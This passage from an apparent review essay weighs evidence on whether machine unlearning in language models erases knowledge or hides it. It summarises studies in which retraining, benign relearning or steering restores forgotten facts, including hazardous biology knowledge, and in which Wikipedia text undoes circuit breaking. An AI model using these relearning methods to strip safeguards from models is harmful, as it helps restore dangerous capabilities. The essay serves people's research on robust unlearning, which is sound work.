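For their fourth set, Deeb and Roger generated random names and birth years and taught them to the model by fine-tuning. Because the years are random, knowing one person's birth year doesn't help predict another's. This set also had a proper control, a model that had never learned the birthdays. After the same retraining, it reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy. That is slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing, but it is the best result from many training settings, and a test of this size has a margin of error of about 5 points.

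On these facts, recovery was high after RMU, which distorts hidden states, but below 35 percent after gradient difference and after training on false answers. Since the original model's accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, a recovery rate below 35 percent means an accuracy below 35 percent, so models trained with the last two methods did hardly better than the one that had never learned the birthdays.

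A further experiment by Deeb and Roger makes it less likely that retraining is just bad at bringing back birthdays. They taught the model the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98 percent. They then unlearned some of them by gradient difference while changing only the second half, which left the weights that held the facts untouched. They also made the model keep other birthdays, so it could not refuse to discuss birthdays in general. Accuracy on the forgotten ones fell to 35 percent, and retraining quickly raised it to 83. Retraining can therefore recover birthdays that are known to be hidden, so its failure in the main experiment is better evidence that those birthdays were gone. It is not proof, because Deeb and Roger expect that if unlearning hid each fact in its own way, retraining on some might not reveal the others.

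The birthday result also depended on a small flaw in the data. In an early version, some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the forgotten information. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates after a reviewer's question, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than what a model learns in pretraining. If so, tests on TOFU could make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on real data, because models learn about TOFU's fictional authors through fine-tuning. However, Deeb and Roger tested only one set of facts learned by fine-tuning, and Xiang and colleagues' steering experiments recovered a good deal of knowledge from TOFU models.

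Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and another method, LLMU, on hazardous biology. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the models' earlier performance. The models are unlikely to have learned the facts anew from such data. But because nothing in it indicates which facts to restore, it is a more serious possibility that the training repaired the models' ability to answer.

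### The same topic or the same kind of sentence

Benign relearning is when a model recovers forgotten answers after training on harmless text that doesn't contain them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters. The model reproduced the passage. The natural explanation was that the passage came back because the new text was on the same topic.

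A later benchmark by Hu and colleagues, BLUR, seemed to confirm this. It compared retraining on texts of high, medium and low relevance. For Harry Potter, these were passages about the character, passages about wizards and magic in general, and "lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. Retraining on more relevant texts brought back more of the forgotten knowledge.

But the texts differed in length, and each model was trained on its text only once, so models with longer texts received more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave all the models the same number of steps and recorded each one's best score during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On Harry Potter, even lorem ipsum worked about as well as the other two texts.

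Lorem ipsum contains no facts about Harry Potter and no hints from which to infer any, so new learning and inference can't explain the higher score. A repaired ability to answer still could, because the score measures how many words a model's reply shares with the original model's reply. A model that has gone from gibberish to ordinary English will share more words even if it gets the facts wrong.

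#### Retraining on other authors' names

In their main experiment, they made Llama-2-7B forget 10 fictional authors from TOFU, then asked it for each author's full name, usually giving a place and date of birth. For the author born in Kuwait City in 1956, the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A reply counted as correct only if it contained the whole name.

The researchers compared two kinds of retraining text. One consisted of other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, which kept the topic but changed the form. The other consisted of requests for the full names of authors the model was supposed to remember, so only the form stayed the same.

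To measure form, they counted the single-character changes d needed to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence)

The same-form questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, and the same-topic questions 0.23. For all three unlearning methods (gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and SCRUB), the same-form questions restored more names than the same-topic questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-topic questions restored no names, while the same-form questions restored names within a few training steps. With SCRUB, which had suppressed the names fastest, the same-form questions restored all of them.

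The same-topic text contained the missing names and even stated that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Yet a retain model, trained without these 10 authors, named none of them after retraining on that text. It also named none after retraining on the same-form questions, which did not contain the names. The unlearned model must therefore have had the names in its weights, since a model that had never learned them could not produce them after the same-form retraining.

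Retraining on answers of the same form seems to have restored only the model's habit of answering, while the fact itself came from the weights. Yoon and colleagues split each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself, then compared the average loss (the negative log-probability) on the two parts. As unlearning went on, the loss on the template grew relative to the loss on the name. Unlearning had mostly taught the model not to begin such sentences. After retraining on other authors' names, the model began them again and could then finish with the right name. Lee and colleagues' patching experiment also supports this reading, since their refusing model still gave a forgotten genre a fairly high probability once the opening of the answer was in place.

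The gradients also fit this account. In the unlearned models, the gradients from the same-form questions pointed in nearly the same direction as those from the target questions, while the gradients from the same-topic questions were much less aligned with them. This alignment is the condition under which rehearsing some items in Hinton and Plaut's network helped the others.

"Form" may not be the right word for the cause, because the same-form and same-topic questions differ in the direction of recall as well as in wording. The target questions and the same-form questions give a description and ask for a name, whereas most of the same-topic questions give the name and ask for something else. One could separate direction from wording by asking for the names of other authors in very different sentences. The BLUR texts don't help here, because their similarities to the Harry Potter questions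 were all between 0.18 and 0.19, too narrow a range to show much about the effect of form.

#### Unlearning with varied questions

If unlearning mostly suppresses a template, varying the wording should make it act on the names instead. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the forget-set questions in many forms and repeated the unlearning with gradient ascent. The loss on templates and names then grew at about the same rate, and after 50 unlearning steps, retraining on the same-form questions brought back no names.

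Unlearning with the original questions also did far more harm to knowledge the model was meant to keep. The model's ROUGE score, which measures word overlap, was 0.10 on TOFU's retain set, compared with 0.41 after unlearning with the varied questions. The first model could hardly answer questions about any author, so there was a lot of damage to repair by retraining it on the authors it was meant to remember.

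The varied wording supports the explanation but doesn't show whether the names were gone. The retraining questions still used the old, uniform wording, which no longer matched what unlearning had suppressed. The average similarity between the retraining questions and the forget-set questions had dropped from 0.45 to 0.22, about the level of the same-topic questions that had failed before. Retraining on equally varied questions would be a fairer test.

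### What came back in 44 unlearned models

The experiments above use a handful of methods each. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, retrained 44 unlearned models, made by applying 11 methods to four language models. Their main subject is a way to measure what unlearning changed inside a model. For each weight θ_i, they calculate how strongly the model's loss L on a set of texts responds to it:

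F_i = average of (∂L/∂θ_i)² over the texts

They then compare the vector of these values in the original model, F, with the corresponding vector in the unlearned model, F′. The relative change is ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖, where the bars mean the length of the vector. They calculate it for the forget set, for neighbouring material that the model should keep, and for general text from Wikipedia.

On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed these values by 7.1 percent for the forget set, 6.0 percent for neighbouring material and 0.2 percent for general text. Gradient ascent changed them by 4.2, 6.9 and 15.3 percent, so it had the largest effect on general text, which it should have affected least. Ataee and Triantafillou use such profiles to distinguish models that barely changed, those that changed mainly on the forget set, those in which the change spread to neighbouring material, and those damaged on all three.

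Forty-four models were each retrained five times over on 50 documents from the forget set, then tested on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Accuracy rose by more than 5 percentage points in 16 of them.

Nineteen of the models had lost less than 5 points of accuracy in unlearning, so they had little to regain. Of the 25 that had lost more than 5 points, 16 regained more than 5 after retraining. Fifteen of those 16 recovered at least 72 percent of their loss, and 13 recovered more than 90 percent. Of the other nine, one had lost only 5.6 points and regained 5.0, and eight were broadly damaged.

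The retraining documents came from the forget set, so they may have taught the models some of the answers, but two results suggest that they taught little. First, three of the Llama-3.1-8B models had forgotten almost nothing, and retraining changed their accuracy by only −0.2 to +0.6 points, although they were getting more than 40 percent of the questions wrong. Second, the models that had forgotten tended to return to their original accuracy. After unlearning with RMU, retraining raised accuracy from 32.9 to 69.4 percent in biology (originally 69.8) and from 25.9 to 44.1 percent in cybersecurity (originally 44.2). New learning would be unlikely to stop so close to the original level in both subjects. Still, a model that had never known the material might learn more from 50 documents than one that already knew it, and only a control model never exposed to the material could show how much.

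Repaired general ability doesn't explain the RMU result either, because accuracy on general questions was 64.7 percent before retraining and 64.6 percent after it.

#### Collapsed models

Gradient ascent left Zephyr-7B scoring 26 percent on general four-option questions, about the same as guessing. Retraining raised its accuracy on the forgotten subjects by 16.5 points, to about 41 percent. The model had lost the ability to answer questions on any subject, so some of the gain must come from recovering that ability. But a model that could answer questions again and lacked the relevant knowledge would not score far above 25 percent, so Zephyr-7B had either kept some of that knowledge or learned it from the documents.

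The same method on Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite result. Accuracy on the forgotten subjects didn't change, but the model's general accuracy only rose from 26.8 to 28.7 percent, so it could still hardly answer anything. When retraining fails to get a model working again, we can't tell from its missing answers whether the facts are still in the weights. Deeb and Roger used more retraining and searched for the best settings, and they often recovered pretrained facts even when they hadn't tried to protect the model's other abilities during unlearning.

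Ataee and Triantafillou found that models with larger internal changes on the forget set tended to recover more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76 among the eight Llama-3.1-8B models that had not collapsed. The accuracy lost in unlearning is a simpler and much better predictor. Its correlation with the accuracy regained in the same eight models is above 0.99, because almost all of the lost accuracy came back.

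### How fast a speech model relearns German

Instead of asking which answers return, one can ask how quickly a model relearns the forgotten material itself. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced this measure for human memory in 1885. He found that people relearn a list they seem to have forgotten in less time than it took them at first, and the time saved, or savings, is evidence of a trace. For a neural network, one can define it as

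savings = 1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps a never-exposed model needs)

The comparison used in the denominator matters a great deal. Deeb and Roger point out that the number of steps needed to relearn something means little by itself, because nobody knows how many steps would show that the information had been removed.

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) measured savings in speech recognition models. The researchers were interested in people adopted from abroad as young children, who lose their first language but later relearn its sounds unusually fast. A special period of early brain development could explain this. An artificial network has no such period, so if it shows the same effect, ordinary learning is enough to produce it.

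The models turn recorded speech into text. Plantinga and colleagues trained some of them on German, then switched abruptly to training only on French. The models lost their German within about 4,000 training steps. Their accuracy in predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9 percent, barely above the 25.4 percent that the system achieved with scrambled input instead of real speech. Their French accuracy ended at 93.6 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for models trained only on French.

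Models previously trained on German relearned it to 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than models trained only on French needed to learn it.

Comparing relearning with first-time learning, as Ebbinghaus did, would have been much easier but misleading. When the German-trained models were switched to French, which was new to them, they reached 80 percent accuracy in 30 percent fewer steps than models learning French from scratch. Training on one language helps with the next, so a model trained on French would probably learn German faster than a new model, even with no earlier training on German. The French-only control accounts for this general advantage.

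A second set of control models started with English, a relative of German, before switching to French. The German-trained models still needed 12.8 percent fewer steps than these controls. Together, the two figures imply that early English saved only about 2 percent compared with French alone. Most of the savings therefore came from early training on German in particular, not from switching languages or from experience with a related language.

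#### What the trace contains

To find the trace, Plantinga and colleagues exchanged groups of layers between the German-trained and the French-only models, let the models adjust briefly to French, and then measured how fast they learned German. Exchanging the four earliest layers narrowed the gap between the two kinds of model the most. They write in their abstract that the German-trained models' advantage disappeared, but in their introduction only that the exchange removed a significant fraction of it, which is the safer claim to rely on. Either way, the result links the savings to weights in the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound before the model distinguishes one speech sound from another.

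So the German-trained models had kept something that helps with German, but probably not German words or spelling. Fast relearning is good evidence that some trace remains, but much weaker evidence that the forgotten knowledge itself is still there. A 14 percent saving also means repeating most of the training, whereas the unlearned models in Ataee and Triantafillou's tests needed only 50 documents to return to nearly their old scores.

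The cause of forgetting also differed. The speech models lost their German through disuse, as training for other purposes changed the weights, much as later learning damaged the old associations in Hinton and Plaut's network. Unlearning deliberately targets particular answers. It could remove more of them than disuse does, or it could merely block them and leave more behind.

One could measure savings after unlearning by retraining the unlearned model and the retain model on the forget set and counting the steps each needs. Random birthdays would suit this test better than a language or a school subject, because general skills would be of little help in learning that an invented Aidan Li was born in 1965.

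## Models in which there is little left to recover

Fast relearning is evidence of a surviving trace only if a retain model learns the same material more slowly, and most of the experiments on pretrained knowledge lacked this comparison. Models learn about Harry Potter, twentieth-century history or hazardous biology from huge amounts of ordinary text, so a retain model for such a subject has to be trained from scratch on data that excludes the subject. This is expensive, but researchers have now done it at a moderate scale.

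### Leaving the material out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on all the data. For the others, a program first flagged every document containing at least two entries from a list of terms typical of hazardous biology. The strong filter dropped all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42 percent of the main training data and 9.36 percent of a smaller, higher-quality portion used at the end. The weak filter dropped the same documents from the main data, but from the final portion it dropped only the flagged documents that a trained classifier also labeled hazardous, which made up 4.96 percent of that portion. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects.

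Always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent on the usual four-option benchmark for this subject. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also used a version that hid the options from the model and compared the probabilities it gave to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

They then trained the filtered models on 24,453 documents about the missing subject, going through them twice. The models showed substantial resistance for the full 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. By comparison, the model that Ataee and Triantafillou had trained to forget with RMU was nearly back to its old scores after 50 documents. "Resistance" is a slightly odd word here, because a filtered model has little to bring back and must learn the subject as new. The extra training was also short,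 at only 0.06 percent of the length of the original training.

The filtered models are not quite ideal retain models. In the final portion of the data, the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, so the strong filter must have removed plenty of harmless biology. A model trained on the harmless documents would probably learn the rest faster. The unfiltered model was also fairly weak, since O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it reached 50 percent on the standard benchmark.

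Even so, the filtered models provide a control that Doshi and Stickland's experiment with unrelated data lacked. Training the filtered models on Wikipedia text didn't change their scores, so this text evidently doesn't teach the subject. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that, much like RMU, redirects the hidden states that unwanted text produces. The answers that returned must therefore have come mostly from knowledge that circuit breaking had left in the weights.

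### Right answers from a model that never learned them

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Their weights were the same in both conditions and contained little information about the subject, so the answers must have come from the prompt. Good performance with the abstract is therefore not evidence that the weights stored the knowledge.

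A model's failure to answer correctly when given the abstract also doesn't show whether it has stored the knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models stopped answering correctly even with the abstract in the prompt. They could no longer use information that was available to them.

In the experiment most relevant to the comparison with Hopfield networks, O'Brien and colleagues temporarily changed the models' hidden states. They optimized a change at five layers so that a model would answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it to new questions. The change worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when they could see the answer options, but not when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it made the models better at exploiting general patterns in multiple-choice questions. In an unlearned model, the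 multiple-choice result alone would have looked like a temporary state recovering forgotten knowledge.

Training results can be misleading in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false versions of the missing documents, expecting this to protect the models further, but it often raised their scores. False text should not teach true facts, so the researchers suggest that familiarity with the field helped the models guess.

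### Copying only what a model outputs

Filtering requires a developer to know before training what the model should not learn. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get a similar result after training. They began with an unusually clean test of whether matching a retain model's behaviour is enough to achieve this.

Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a small model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the retain model, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model, and a third model with random starting weights, to give the same probabilities as the retain model on text in both languages, until all three behaved nearly alike. But when they trained the three models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at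 about the same rate. A second experiment, in which the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, had the same result.

A repaired ability to answer doesn't explain the fast recovery here, because the matching had left the bilingual model working as well as the retain model. All three models also saw the same Korean text. The main remaining difference is their starting weights, so some trace of Korean must have survived in the bilingual model even though its outputs no longer showed it. As with the speech models that relearned German, the trace could be a general skill without including particular words or facts.

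#### Why the trace stays behind

Training one model to reproduce another's output probabilities is called distillation. The model being copied is the teacher and the one that learns is the student. Distillation reduces

KL = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i and q_i are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token i. Changing the student's score for token i changes this quantity at the rate q_i − p_i, so the teacher affects the student only through p. Suppose two teachers give exactly the same probabilities for every text used in the distillation, but one of them also has hidden knowledge of Korean. Two students with the same random starting weights would then turn out identical.

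The same formula explains why the bilingual model kept its trace. Once its probabilities match the retain model's, q_i − p_i is zero and training stops changing the weights. Knowledge that doesn't show in the outputs can therefore remain in the weights, whereas a fresh student starts without any.

This works only if the teacher's outputs reveal nothing. One of the unlearning methods that Lee, Foote and colleagues used trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens in Korean text. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4. A uniform guess over the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would score about 12.5, so there was hardly anything left to copy. Gradient difference, another method, pushed the loss above 30, which means the model gave the correct tokens far less probability than a uniform guess would. A student could in principle learn from that pattern.

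With all three methods tested, students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some relearned almost as slowly as the model that had never seen the material. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher still got 6.8 percent of the forgotten problems right and only 62 percent of the retained ones, compared with 1.3 and 80 percent for the teacher trained towards even probabilities.

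#### A partly damaged student

A fresh student takes about as many training steps as the original model did. The main saving is in labelling, because the unlearning step needs labels for less than 0.01 percent of the data, whereas filtering has to check all of it. To save compute as well, Lee, Foote and colleagues started from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − s) θ_unlearned + s b N

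Here N is random noise, b sets its size, and s is the share of the old weights that it replaces. They call the whole procedure UNDO. To measure how well it works, they used

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where P is performance on the forgotten material after relearning. A value of 0 means that the student relearns as easily as the unlearned model, and 1 means that it is as slow as a model trained on filtered data. Robustness rose with s, and so did the compute needed to repair the student. In the language experiment even s = 0.2 helped noticeably, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness for 60 to 80 percent of the compute of retraining.

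UNDO worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model, with hazardous biology and cybersecurity as the forget sets. It slowed relearning, but general knowledge fell by about 5 percentage points, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. With more damage (s = 0.6), the model's accuracy on general four-option questions ended at 25 percent, the same as guessing. Lee, Foote and colleagues blame the short repair, which used 0.015 percent as much text as Gemma's original training. They expect a developer with more compute to do better, which is plausible but untested.

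The Gemma experiment also left out the noise and only multiplied the weights by 0.75. This scaling alone erases nothing, since dividing by 0.75 would restore the original weights. Any erasure must have happened during the repair, as the shrunken weights adjusted to a teacher that no longer showed the knowledge. This may be another reason a short repair achieved less.

### What newer methods achieve

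Several methods from 2026 are designed to resist relearning without training a new student. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to recognize whose data an answer came from, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that the classifier does not trace to the forget set. After this training, Llama-2-7B scored 0.407 for word overlap on TOFU's forget set, close to the retain model's 0.381 and far below the original 0.908.

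When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the forget set, their method gained less than gradient ascent, negative preference optimization or refusal training, but more than the retain model. The comparison with the other unlearning methods overstates their method's advantage, because Lu and colleagues measured each model's gain from its own starting score. Gradient ascent started at 0.000 and refusal training at 0.028, so both could gain a great deal just by producing ordinary sentences again. The comparison with the retain model is fairer, because the two started at nearly the same level, and it suggests that some trace of the forgotten knowledge had survived.

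In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) make a model uncertain about each token of the forget set, but stop increasing the uncertainty once it reaches 70 percent of its maximum. Their method scored well on ordinary tests and reworded questions. After one pass of training on the forget set, however, its combined score for forgetting and usefulness fell by 69 percent on average, compared with 61 percent for a rival method. They ran each experiment only once. The forget set contains the answers, and they did not give a retain model the same training, so part of the drop could be new learning.

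In this case, though, the design already settles whether the knowledge survives. BLADE never changes the trained weights W₀. It adds a small correction to them,

W′ = W₀ + (c/r) B A

where B and A are narrow matrices, r is their width and c is a constant. Switching the correction off brings back the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list as a practical advantage. The arrangement resembles Hinton and Plaut's two sets of weights with the roles reversed, since the old knowledge stays in the permanent weights and the added ones hide it. A developer could merge the two before releasing the model, so that outsiders could not simply switch the correction off.

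Other results from the same year are stronger. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models that had forgotten equally well before retraining, which avoids the problem of unequal starting scores. On both datasets, adding its method, MCU, lowered the accuracy the models regained on facts left out of the retraining. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that, after negative preference optimization, 60 examples brought Zephyr-7B back to 63 percent on hazardous biology, but only to 36 percent when the paper's method, BECON, was added.

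However, an immunized model could relearn facts slowly while still storing them, because immunization aims to make a model hard to retrain on certain material. One could check by training the model on comparable facts that it had never learned. If it learned those just as slowly, its slow relearning would be weak evidence that the original facts had been erased.

How far the weights have moved is also a poor guide to how well a model resists recovery of the forgotten knowledge. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that resistance depends on changing the weights that matter most for the forget set while sparing those that matter for everything else. A large change in the wrong weights may only damage the model, and resistance isn't useful in a model that can no longer do anything.

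### Subtracting a pattern from a Hopfield network

A thought experiment shows what complete erasure would mean for temporary plasticity. In a Hopfield network, one could remove pattern 1 by changing every connection to

J′_ij = J_ij − (1/N) ξ_i^1 ξ_j^1

The unlearned network is then identical to the retain network, the one that would exist if pattern 1 had never been stored.

In the earlier example of 1,000 neurons and 200 random patterns, the cue had an overlap of 0.46 with pattern 1, and the first update with J raised the overlap to about 0.70. With J′, the first update from the same cue lowers the overlap to about zero, because the target contributes no signal and the other 199 patterns contribute only noise (assuming that no neuron is connected to itself).

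Temporary plasticity could hold the network near the cue, since it can hold a state that was never stored, but it could not correct the cue's errors. The target is random, so nothing in the cue or in J′ indicates which 27 percent of the neurons are wrong. The temporary connections grow out of the cue and J′, so they contain no such information either. It follows that, on average,

final overlap with pattern 1 = 0.46 × (overlap between the final state and the cue)

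The last factor cannot exceed 1. If plasticity left 90 percent of the neurons as they were in the cue, that factor would be 0.8 and the overlap with pattern 1 would be about 0.37. The formula holds for any strength or timescale of plasticity, as long as nobody supplies information about the pattern. In a network of this size, random variation would change the result by only about 0.03.

The subtraction has to be exact. Subtracting the pattern twice would reverse its signal, and the first update would take the overlap from 0.46 to about −0.70. The network would then move away from the pattern, as some unlearned language models avoid the right answer.

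Real memories are also related to one another, unlike these random patterns. Suppose four of the remaining patterns each agree with pattern 1 on 75 percent of the neurons, an overlap of 0.5. The cue then has an overlap of about 0.23 with each of them, and each contributes half of that to the signal towards pattern 1. Together they replace the entire missing signal, 4 × 0.23 × 0.5 = 0.46. They also add noise where they disagree, so the first update raises the overlap to about 0.56 instead of 0.70. Plasticity would now have an improved state to maintain, although the network no longer stores pattern 1. A network that had never stored pattern 1 would improve by the same amount, because it has the same connections, J′.
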